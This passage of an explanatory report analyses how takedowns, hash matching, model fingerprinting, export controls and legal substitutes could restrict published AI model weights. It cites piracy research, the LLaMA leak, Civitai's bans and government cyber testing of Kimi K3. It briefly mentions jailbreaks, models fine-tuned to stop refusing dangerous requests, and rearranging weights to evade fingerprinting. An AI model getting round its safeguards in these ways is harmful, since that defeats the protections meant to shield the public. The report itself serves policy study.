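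ComplexDiscovery explains that an Entity List designation mainly restricts exports to the listed company. On that reading, it would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the company's weights. PPC Land describes the designation more broadly, as effectively cutting off American access to the company. Sanctions could restrict dealings with the developer, unless a court treated weights as exempt "informational materials".

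Opponents may also learn of an executive order too late to organise. Engineers had eight months between PIPA's introduction and the blackout to study its text and explain its flaws, but the administration does not appear to have published a draft of the hosting order. Companies that object to such an order would have to persuade officials privately or sue after it took effect. A public protest would also be harder to organise, because far more people would notice Wikipedia closing for a day than a model-sharing site used mainly by developers.

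## Notice and takedown: removing files from the places people look

Since 1998, Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has let US copyright owners ask a host to remove a file without going to court. A host that complies does not have to pay damages for what its users posted. This is a simpler remedy for sites that cooperate, while SOPA and PIPA targeted foreign sites that ignore complaints.

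### The copyright procedure

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes five steps.

1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work, shows where the infringing copy is and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised it.
2. The host removes the copy "expeditiously". The law sets no number of days, but large hosts generally have to act faster than small ones.
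3. The host tells the user who posted the copy.
4. The user may send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake.
5. The host restores the copy after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has sued the user by then.

A host may ignore a notice, but it then risks losing its protection if the owner sues. That protection matters less now that *Cox v. Sony* has made such suits harder to win. Hosts do not have to look for infringing files, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. If another user posts the same film the next day, the owner has to find it and send another notice.

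The procedure is harder on users than on complainants. A complainant swears under penalty of perjury only that they are the owner or the owner's agent. A user who objects must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the authority of a US federal court. Even then, the file stays offline for at least two weeks.

### Billions of requests

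Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to an early study summarised by CREATe, a copyright research centre. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google's search engine processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025. One notice can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the growth is still enormous. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of the 2025 requests.

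Google removed 54 per cent of the links. Another 35 per cent led to pages that were not yet in its index, and Google put these on a list to keep them out of future results. It had already received complaints about a further 8 per cent, and took no action on about 3 per cent. A search engine can remove only its own links, so none of this deletes a file. Pirate sites keep creating new addresses for the same material, and the complainants' software tries to predict them. The number of requests could therefore keep rising without pirated books becoming scarcer.

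In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied the accuracy of takedown requests. They checked by hand a random sample of 1,826 from 108 million requests made over six months of 2013, nearly all of them to Google's search engine. In 4.2 per cent of the sample, the link plainly did not lead to the work named in the complaint. For example, one request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*. That error rate implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set.

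A much larger share of requests, 28.4 per cent, raised clear doubts about their validity. Some pointed to a page of search results instead of a particular file. Others concerned material that might count as fair use, the exception in US law for purposes such as criticism and teaching. MarkMonitor, the company that tracked Cox's customers for the record industry, was still sending tens of thousands of requests about file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012.

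A critique on a University of Akron blog called the study "narrow and misleading". The study is narrow, since it covers little besides one search engine. Google paid for part of it but had no say in the methods. A questionable request may also be correct. The 4.2 per cent figure is harder to dismiss. It may even be too low, because the researchers gave complainants the benefit of the doubt whenever the material had already disappeared.

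Automation was not the only cause of error. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70 per cent were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, but when Urban and colleagues excluded hers, 36.8 per cent of the rest were still questionable. Hosts told the researchers that users rarely send counter-notices, so most mistakes probably go uncorrected.

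### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Copyright is little help to someone whose former partner posts an intimate photo of them, because the copyright usually belongs to whoever took the picture. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives the person in the picture a right to have it removed. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies". The act also makes publishing such an image a federal crime in many circumstances.

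The act makes removal a legal duty, whereas copyright law makes it a condition of protection from lawsuits. Unlike copyright law, the act gives the person who posted the image no right to send a counter-notice. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, but it can face a penalty of up to $53,088 per offence for leaving an unlawful one online, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. A cautious platform will therefore remove almost anything that someone reports. Congress accepted the risk that lawful images would be removed because an intimate image can do lasting damage in the two weeks that a copyright dispute may take.

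The removal duty covers public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, but not email or broadband providers. It may not clearly cover AI-made images. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that the act's criminal part mentions "digital forgeries" separately, while its removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could still apply the duty to forgeries, since the act defines them as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

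The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. It opened a website for complaints and had written to 15 large companies the week before (FTC, 2026). *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (FTC, 2026) suggests that platforms give every request a number so that victims can follow its progress. The FTC also warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, that they appeared to be breaking the law. In September it published further advice for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). These steps do not show whether images now disappear faster or whether fewer people post them.

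The act applies to images but not to the models that make them. A site that hosts both could have to delete a fake nude within two days but could keep hosting the model that produced it.

### How a host recognises a copy

A host can find further copies of a file it has removed by hash matching, which compares the files' fingerprints. An exact hash, the simplest kind of fingerprint, changes completely if anything in the file changes. SHA-256, a standard method, turns "hello" into a fingerprint beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint are almost certainly identical, but anyone can avoid a match by changing a single character.

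A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, when a picture's file changes but the picture still looks the same. A simple version shrinks the picture to nine squares, measures the brightness of each, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others.

| Picture | Brightness of the nine squares | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 190, 60, 180, 90, 50, 170, 80, 40 | 110100100 |
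| Brightened copy | 210, 200, 70, 190, 100, 60, 180, 90, 50 | 110100100 |
| Copy with a pale logo in the middle | 200, 190, 60, 180, 130, 50, 170, 80, 40 | 110110100 |

A host that allows one digit to differ would catch both copies. With only nine digits, many unrelated pictures would also match by chance, so real systems use much longer fingerprints.

Large technology companies use this method against child sexual abuse material. The best-known system is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit, and similar organisations share fingerprints of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it but not to search for it, though many do.

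A match to a confirmed abuse image is strong evidence that a file is illegal, because possessing such an image is itself a crime, with very few exceptions. A copy of a song may be licensed or fair use, so a host that matches a file to a song still doesn't know whether the copy is illegal.

Hash matching can't recognise an image that no analyst has seen. For new images, some companies use AI classifiers, which can mistake innocent photos for abuse. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his son's infection for a doctor. Perceptual hashes can also match unrelated images. In 2021 Apple announced plans to check customers' photos with a system called NeuralHash. Programmers soon produced two unrelated pictures with the same hash, and Apple later dropped the plan. Companies make tens of millions of reports a year, but these totals also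 depend on how hard the companies look, so they don't measure how much abuse material is circulating.

### Why the method works poorly for weights

An exact hash can identify re-posted copies of the same weights file. It takes little computation, and Hugging Face already displays SHA-256 hashes for large files. But ordinary users often alter weights for reasons unrelated to avoiding detection. For example, quantisation might round the weights 0.137, −0.482 and 0.291 to 0.1, −0.5 and 0.3. The model would do nearly the same job, but its hash would be entirely different.

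A closer equivalent to a perceptual hash would compare the weights themselves and tolerate small differences. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for whether two models began training from the same randomly assigned weights. Fine-tuned copies retain traces of those starting weights. Across 210 pairs of open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair, even after extensive fine-tuning.

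Someone could hide a model's origin from a simple comparison of the numbers by rearranging the model's internal units without changing its answers. The team therefore developed another test, which first matches the corresponding units in the two models. It could find individual layers that one model had taken from another. Other researchers have identified related models from their answers alone, though less reliably.

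Fingerprinting methods reveal a model's ancestry but not its abilities. A version fine-tuned to write medical notes and a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests may both be close relatives of the same permitted model. An unrelated model may have the same dangerous ability, and a model trained on another model's answers can acquire some of that model's abilities without inheriting any of its weights. A host could use fingerprinting to identify descendants of a banned model, but someone would still have to test what each one does.

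Gun files are easier to compare than AI models. *Data Management Challenges for Internet-Scale 3D Search Engines* (Williams, Scott and colleagues, 2022) describes Thangs, a search engine with 14.8 million 3D designs that can search for identical objects, similar ones, or a known part inside a larger object. Small changes to a design's surface can still disrupt some of these methods. But a design that no longer resembles a working gun part probably won't work as one, whereas two models can have completely different weights and give equally useful answers.

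### The leak of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download the weights over BitTorrent, which has no central operator to receive a complaint.

Meta sent copyright notices to sites where people had posted the model. One, dated 20 March, asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the weights. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), Meta eventually gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest its notices.

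Altered versions were appearing by then. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had released software that could run a quantised LLaMA on a laptop. The academic team that made Vicuna, a fine-tuned version, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, which anyone who had LLaMA could add to the original weights. An exact hash of the original would not have matched the quantised version or Vicuna.

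In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, that almost anyone could download, so nobody can know how scarce the first model might have become if enforcement had continued. The leak is also poor evidence about harm, because no one measured how much misuse it caused or how much the notices prevented.

Not every developer has tried to remove a leaked model. When a quantised model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024, the company's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

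### Does anyone own the weights?

If a user had answered one of Meta's notices with a valid counter-notice, Meta would have had to sue within about two weeks to keep the material offline. It might then have had to persuade a judge that it owned a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley think most developers would lose this argument, for two reasons.

First, US copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights. The Copyright Office refuses to register pictures that a machine made from a short written prompt, because the user did not control how the machine carried out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's control over each weight is at least as remote as that user's control over the picture.

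Henderson and Lemley's other reason is that copyright does not protect procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could reply that copying a program's object code infringes copyright even though people can't read it. They answer that object code is usually a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights.

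A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But the developer rarely owns that data, and gathering everything available online involves little creative selection. No court appears to have settled whether copyright protects weights, so a takedown notice for them may be valid, and many hosts will comply rather than contest it.

The same doubt weakens the licences that come with open-weight models. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, prohibits using the model for violence, harassment or impersonation. If the developer owns a copyright in the model, it can sometimes sue for infringement when a user breaks such terms. Otherwise it has to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only people who accepted the terms, and someone who got the file from a stranger may not have. Federal copyright law can also override state contract claims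 that would restrict copying much as a copyright would.

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. Policymakers still rely on these terms. Meta cited its licence when a US agency asked about the risks of open models, and the agency suggested that the government might review licences before release. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban particular harmful uses, partly because private terms can also stop researchers and competitors from doing useful work.

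### Removals by Civitai and Hugging Face

A host can remove a model under its own rules, without a copyright claim. The largest removals have involved image models, many of them adapters, which are small files that change what a larger model produces. An adapter may do only one thing, such as reproduce a particular person's face, and its uploader usually gives it a name and sample pictures so that others can find it. This makes an adapter much easier to recognise than a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability.

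*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the models depicted women. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, but it allowed models of their faces, which users could combine with models for making sexual images.

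In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. It was losing its card payment service at the time and told users that prospective payment partners required the change. So the pressure came largely from payment companies, which don't store any models. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had worked together to re-post more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

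The re-posted models amount to about a seventh of the Oxford total, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same models and neither includes private copies. The ban probably made these models harder to find for people who had only browsed Civitai. It did not stop an organised group from saving thousands of them, and nobody has measured whether fewer women became victims.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory used PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, and other tools to look for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge list of links to pictures that developers had used to train image models. It identified more than 3,000 suspected cases and confirmed over 1,000. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it from Hugging Face and later published a cleaned version. Hash matching worked because the investigators were looking for known pictures.

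It could not do the same for the models already trained on the list. The Stanford team recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on one of these, Stable Diffusion 1.5, unless those models had added safeguards. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face without giving a clear reason. Another account there soon offered a copy, openly labelled as a mirror of the deleted one. Hugging Face could have used an exact hash to block identical files, but it had no rule against the model, which many people use for lawful work.

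### What makes a removal last

Civitai's ban would have been more effective if Hugging Face had enforced the same rule. The two sites could share fingerprints of banned adapters, as companies do for abuse images, and reject exact copies as users upload them. This would miss retrained versions, but most people who re-post thousands of files are unlikely to retrain each one.

Sites are more likely to remove a file when possessing it is a crime, because it has no lawful users who would object. Anyone who saves a copy for others also risks prosecution. Britain has made it a crime to possess image models made to produce child sexual abuse material. A ban on possessing a general-purpose model would be much harder to justify.

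For a model of that kind, notices are most likely to help in the first hours after a leak, when few people have the file. Meta sent its notice to GitHub more than two weeks after the link appeared on 4chan.

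## Legal services as a substitute for piracy

Blocks, lawsuits and takedown notices make pirated copies harder to get. Rights holders can also try to win pirates over with legal copies that are cheap and easy to use. Steve Jobs, then chief executive of Apple, said in 2003 that nobody would ever stop piracy and that the industry had to "compete with it". James Gianopulos, co-chairman of the film studio Twentieth Century Fox, replied in effect that nobody can compete with free copies. Many people now think Jobs was right, and that services such as Netflix and Spotify reduced piracy more than enforcement did. The best evidence comes from times when the legal supply changed suddenly.

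### NBC leaves iTunes

In 2007 the US television network NBC fell out with Apple because NBC wanted to vary its prices, while Apple charged the same for nearly every television episode on its iTunes store. NBC reportedly supplied 40 per cent of the store's video. Apple removed all of NBC's video on 1 December, while programmes from the networks ABC, CBS and Fox stayed on the store.

Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues used those three networks to estimate how much people would have pirated NBC's programmes if those had stayed too (*Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, 2010). They recorded daily downloads from Mininova, then the most popular site for finding BitTorrent files, for two weeks before the removal and two weeks after. Piracy of NBC's older episodes rose by 11.4 per cent more than piracy of the other networks' episodes, with a margin of error from 3.4 to 19.4 per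 cent.

Piracy rose by about 48,000 downloads a day, although NBC had been selling only about 23,000 episodes a day on iTunes. The researchers suggest that starting to pirate takes effort, because people have to learn to use BitTorrent and overcome any scruples. After that, each further episode takes almost no effort, so they download more than they used to buy. The estimate is too imprecise to establish that the extra piracy exceeded the lost sales. But if the explanation is right, some customers should have kept pirating when NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008. Piracy of its programmes then fell by less than it had risen, but the return coincided with a new television season, and chance could account for the whole fall.

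Within two weeks of the removal, another 147 NBC episodes had appeared on Mininova, including whole seasons of *Saved by the Bell* and *Xena: Warrior Princess*. No more appeared from the other networks. Programmes that few people want can become unavailable on BitTorrent, and the researchers suspect that former iTunes customers created enough demand to bring these series back. If so, selling the series on iTunes had helped keep pirated copies scarce.

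However, most piracy of NBC's programmes happened whether or not iTunes sold them. The study's averages imply that people downloaded about 400,000 pirated copies of these episodes a day from Mininova alone while iTunes was still selling them.

### Free television and people who already pirate

Price may explain why so many people ignored iTunes, but Hulu, an advert-funded streaming site, was free. On 6 July 2009 ABC added the latest five episodes of each of nine series to Hulu. In *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age* (2015), Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues compared these series with 62 others whose availability on Hulu did not change. Over the next four weeks, pirated downloads of ABC's series fell by 41 per cent. Downloads of the other series also fell, by 23 per cent, because interest fades between seasons. A fuller analysis estimated that Hulu reduced piracy of ABC's series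 by about 18 per cent, but with only nine series, a difference that large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. Over shorter periods the estimated reduction was about 15 per cent and was less likely to be due to chance.

*The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2017) reports a randomised trial that found a weaker effect. A telecommunications company randomly selected some households from a group that had used BitTorrent and gave them 45 days of on-demand access to ten premium film and television channels. These households watched 4.6 per cent more television and downloaded 4.2 per cent less data than the others, but were just as likely to use BitTorrent.

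The choice of programmes partly explains this. The researchers estimated how well the channels suited each household's tastes and calculated that a perfect match would have made a household 18 per cent less likely to use BitTorrent. Even a catalogue as large as Netflix's in the United States would have matched only about half of what these households wanted, and they would have paid at most $3.25 a month for it.

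The researchers conclude that film companies must first make piracy more troublesome. That conclusion suits the film industry, which helps to fund the Carnegie Mellon centre behind this trial and the British blocking study. But random selection makes the main result hard to dismiss. It also fits the NBC result, because the households in the trial had already learned to use BitTorrent, while many iTunes customers probably had not. Legal services may be better at keeping people from starting to pirate than at getting them to stop.

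### What Spotify displaced

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, studied music, where the case that convenient legal services reduce piracy is strongest. Spotify grew at different speeds in different countries, so they checked whether piracy and sales fell more where its use grew faster. Using 2013 data from 21 countries, they estimated that every 47 songs streamed on Spotify replaced one pirated download. The effect is larger than it may sound, because someone who downloads a song may play it dozens of times.

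Spotify also replaced purchases. In US data from 2013 to early 2015, every 137 streams displaced the sale of one track. Record companies received about 82 cents for a track and 0.7 cents for a stream, so 137 streams earned them about 96 cents. Given the uncertainty in these figures, Aguiar and Waldfogel judged that streaming income roughly offset the lost sales. Piracy fell, but the industry's main complaint against piracy was lost income, and that income did not clearly recover.

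The estimates rely on limited data, because Spotify published weekly figures only for the 50 most popular songs in each country and the researchers had to scale these up about elevenfold. When they compared artists instead of countries, the most streamed artists were also the most pirated, presumably because streaming and piracy both reflect popularity. Waldfogel had been a consultant to Pandora, another music streaming company. The later journal version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), could no longer separate the effects of individual streaming services, but still found that the services together displaced piracy.

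### Did piracy return as streaming split up?

Film studios and television networks later withdrew many programmes from Netflix to start their own services, and subscription prices rose. Many commentators expected viewers to go back to piracy. The usual evidence comes from MUSO, which counts visits to pirate sites and sells anti-piracy services. Its *Unlicensed Demand Report* (2023) gives more than 219 billion visits for 2022. Its *2024 Piracy trends and insights* (2025) gives 216.3 billion for 2024, down 5.7 per cent, which implies about 229 billion in 2023.

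The European Union's figures follow a similar pattern. Piracy was declining slowly until 2021, when television piracy reversed the trend, as Digital TV News reported in *EU digital piracy up 3.3% in 2022*. Piracy then levelled off at about 10.2 visits per internet user a month, according to *Trends in Digital Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024). The EU's intellectual property office takes its counts of website visits from MUSO, as Bornas Cayuela (2026) explains in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, so these figures are not independent confirmation.

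The rise has since reversed. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) reports 185.6 billion visits in 2025, down 14.2 per cent from 2024. MUSO has a commercial interest in piracy looking like a serious problem, so a steep fall in its figures is more credible than a steep rise would be.

| Material | Visits in 2024 (billions) | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96.8 | 83.4 | −13.8% |
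| Publishing, mostly manga | 66.4 | 65.8 | −0.9% |
| Film | 24.3 | 16.8 | −30.9% |
| Software | 14.9 | 11.2 | −24.5% |
| Music | 14.0 | 8.4 | −40.3% |

MUSO argues that piracy recedes where legal services satisfy demand. Music fits this argument because one subscription covers most of what a listener wants. Manga fits too, since unofficial translations often appear before licensed ones. Film fits less well, because film piracy fell more than twice as fast as television piracy even though films and series are spread across many of the same competing services. MUSO credits quicker online releases, but also says that the Hollywood strikes of 2023 left fewer new films to pirate. For live sport, where rights are costly and scattered, MUSO's percentages imply that visits to pirate streams fell from about 9.9 billion to 9.7 billion. MUSO calls sport the fastest-growing kind of television piracy,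 but only its share grew.

Visits are also an incomplete measure of piracy, because one visit may yield a single episode or thousands of songs. MUSO's total leaves out illegal IPTV, pirate television services that often charge a subscription. According to *La fréquentation des sites pirates chute de 70 %* (Legouge, 2026), Arcom has recorded a 70 per cent fall in visits to pirate sites in France, while illegal IPTV keeps growing. Some of the apparent fall in piracy may therefore be people switching to IPTV. People who subscribe to a pirate service are willing to pay something, and may want a single cheap service that carries everything, which the legal market no longer offers.

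### Enforcement needs somewhere to send people

People may give up on a pirate site that becomes harder to use, but they will pay for a legal service only if it offers something they want at a price they accept. France's warning letters and Megaupload's closure increased sales at online shops that already existed. Britain blocked The Pirate Bay when Netflix had only just launched in the country, and the block brought no lasting gain.

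Legal services depend on enforcement too, because piracy limits what they can charge. Aguiar and Waldfogel suggest that if record companies made Spotify charge $25 a month, its users might go back to piracy. Smith and Telang, in *Why Digital Media Require a Strategic Rethink*, advise companies to make "legal content easier to get, and pirated content riskier".

This makes it difficult to say which approach did more. A viewer who loses a pirate site and subscribes to Netflix has responded to both. The decline in music piracy is good evidence that convenience reduces piracy, though record companies were suing and blocking pirate services over the same years. For film and television, the evidence doesn't show that convenience did more, since even free programmes did not change most existing pirates' habits.

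### What a safer AI model can replace

Most people who use AI to translate, summarise or write software don't need a particular open-weight model. A cheap hosted model with safeguards would do the same work. Users who need the file itself, such as hospitals that keep records on their own machines, could use an open-weight model whose developer had filtered out dangerous knowledge. This depends on whether the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested on small models also works on large ones.

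Good substitutes would make restricting a dangerous model less burdensome. The startups objected to a ban on Chinese models over cost and dependence on a few suppliers. Permitted open-weight models of similar price and quality, from several developers, would weaken those objections. These substitutes would have to be available before the restriction began.

Substitutes would do much less to reduce harm. A film studio gains whenever a pirate becomes a customer, but moving a law firm to a safer model prevents no attack, because the firm was never going to carry one out. Someone who wants help with a pathogen is looking for what the safer model lacks. In the television trial, free channels reduced piracy only among households that liked what was on them. In Russia, which is a closer parallel, legal streaming services grew by about 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, but the pirates' audience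 also grew, by almost 6 per cent. BFM.ru's *Российские онлайн-кинотеатры обогнали пиратов по росту трафика* (2026) explains that pirates keep a niche in foreign films and series that no legal service in the country carries.

A legal substitute could still hinder attackers indirectly. If lawful users abandoned a banned model, fewer people would store and share it, and it might become as hard to find as pirated copies of old *Xena* episodes were while iTunes sold the show. This would matter most for obscure models, because a famous one would probably survive in private collections.

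Some people have good reasons to want a restricted capability, as Hugging Face did when closed models would not help it analyse a break-in. If running an open-weight model takes extra effort the first time, as piracy seems to, a security team that has set one up may go on using it for other work. To prevent this, hosted services would have to give verified defenders fuller access before they need it. Suddenly withdrawing a hosted model carries the same risk. Customers who lost access to two Anthropic models after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 had a reason to set up a downloaded model, and some may not have come back, though no one appears to have measured this.

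Neither kind of substitute helps a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and can't send its data to an outside company. A hosted model would expose the data, and a filtered open-weight model would lack the necessary knowledge of virology. The developer could give the laboratory a removable virology module, like those Roland and colleagues tested, to run on its own machines, but the module could then leak like any other file.

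## Measures taken against published model weights, 2023 to 2026

Governments have done little about model weights that are already public. When Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta itself sent the takedown notices. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models, and the Commerce Department's July 2024 report recommended monitoring the risks rather than restricting publication. Later measures have mostly applied to developers before publication or to customers afterwards.

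| Measure | When it applies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export licence for the weights of large closed models (January 2025) | Before publication | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices in Texas, Australia and elsewhere (from January 2025) | After publication | In force |
| US order to Anthropic about two hosted models (June 2026) | Before publication | Lifted after nearly three weeks |
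| US government access to leading models ahead of release (June 2026) | Before publication | Voluntary, and reportedly not for open-weight models |
| Chinese export controls on AI technology (October 2026) | Before publication | Draft, with compulsory registration meanwhile |
| British offence covering image models made to produce child abuse material | Before and after publication | Law |

### The export rule that exempted published models

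In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department placed export controls on model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, unless an exception applied.

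The rule did not cover open-weight models or smaller closed ones (King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*). The exemption made little difference at first. Gomes estimates that Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, which is less than half the threshold.

Oddly, the exemption for published weights meant that a developer might need a licence to send its largest model to one foreign customer but not to post the same model for everyone. In the Liberator dispute, the State Department had taken the opposite view, that posting a file was an export. Gomes explains the exemption by the difficulty of enforcing controls once weights are public. That is a good reason not to pursue copies, but it doesn't explain why the first publication needed no licence, since the developer still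 holds every copy before then.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Chris McGuire, an export control specialist, told the technology podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models, even as it introduced new ones.

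### The order that switched off two hosted models

The Commerce Department imposed the new controls on 12 June 2026 in a private "is informed" letter to Anthropic, a type of letter it uses to tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence. The letter covered the use of Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lawfare reports that the department was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the models' safeguards against hacking.

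Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards.

Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The 2025 rule had formally covered models, but this control was the first to cut off users. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown warns in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that if remote use of a model counts as an export, the department could claim authority over many cloud services with foreign users. No court appears to have settled the question.

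The letter restricted access more effectively than any measure against films or gun files. It removed two products worldwide almost at once, because every answer came from Anthropic's machines and Anthropic obeyed. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the same letter could only have made it take down its own download page. The department would have had to find everyone who already had the file and send each of them an order, and many would have been outside its reach.

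Nobody has measured whether the order prevented any attacks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. Lawfare's example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the day after the letter and advertised as available across borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the release was not a response to the order. The order did give it useful publicity. GLM-5.2 was also a poor replacement for the ability that had worried the government, since in tests the following month it was far behind the leading American models at hacking.

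### Testing Kimi K3 before its release

Those tests were part of a study of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. That gave governments eleven days to examine the model before anyone could download it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the time to test K3's hacking ability. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

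In one test, the model had to build a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

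In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

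K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public cannot switch them off. For an ordinary attacker, K3 may therefore be closer to its American rivals than the scores suggest. However, K3 adds less risk than its scores suggest, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2.

The results had no effect on the release. Neither government had authority over Moonshot, and neither appears to have tried to stop the release. The assessment could still help defenders know what to expect, though four days was very little time to prepare. Publication was still quick by past standards. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in 2025, but the results went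 unpublished for months.

### A file that few people can run

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. The file is 1.56 terabytes and holds 2.8 trillion weights (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is about four and a half bits per weight, so the published version is already quantised. Holding it in memory still takes about twenty data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Most people who want K3 will therefore use a copy that some company hosts. On the day of the release, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These companies can monitor use, so a very large open-weight model can still be controlled in some of the ways a hosted one can, at least until the hardware gets cheaper.

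K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models, and whose total revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot presumably wants a share of the hosts' income, but the clause also makes those hosts easier for the US government to regulate. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports the view of Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of "information", which is exempt from some US controls. A contract with a Chinese company looks much more like the kind of dealing those controls cover.

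If the government used this power, it could push K3 off large American hosting services. Smaller hosts could still offer it without signing anything, as could foreign hosts that ignore American rules.

### Threats against Moonshot and what followed

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of obtaining advanced American chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand, and of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable 5's answers, it worked quickly, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 only on 9 June and the export order kept that model offline for much of the time before K3 appeared.

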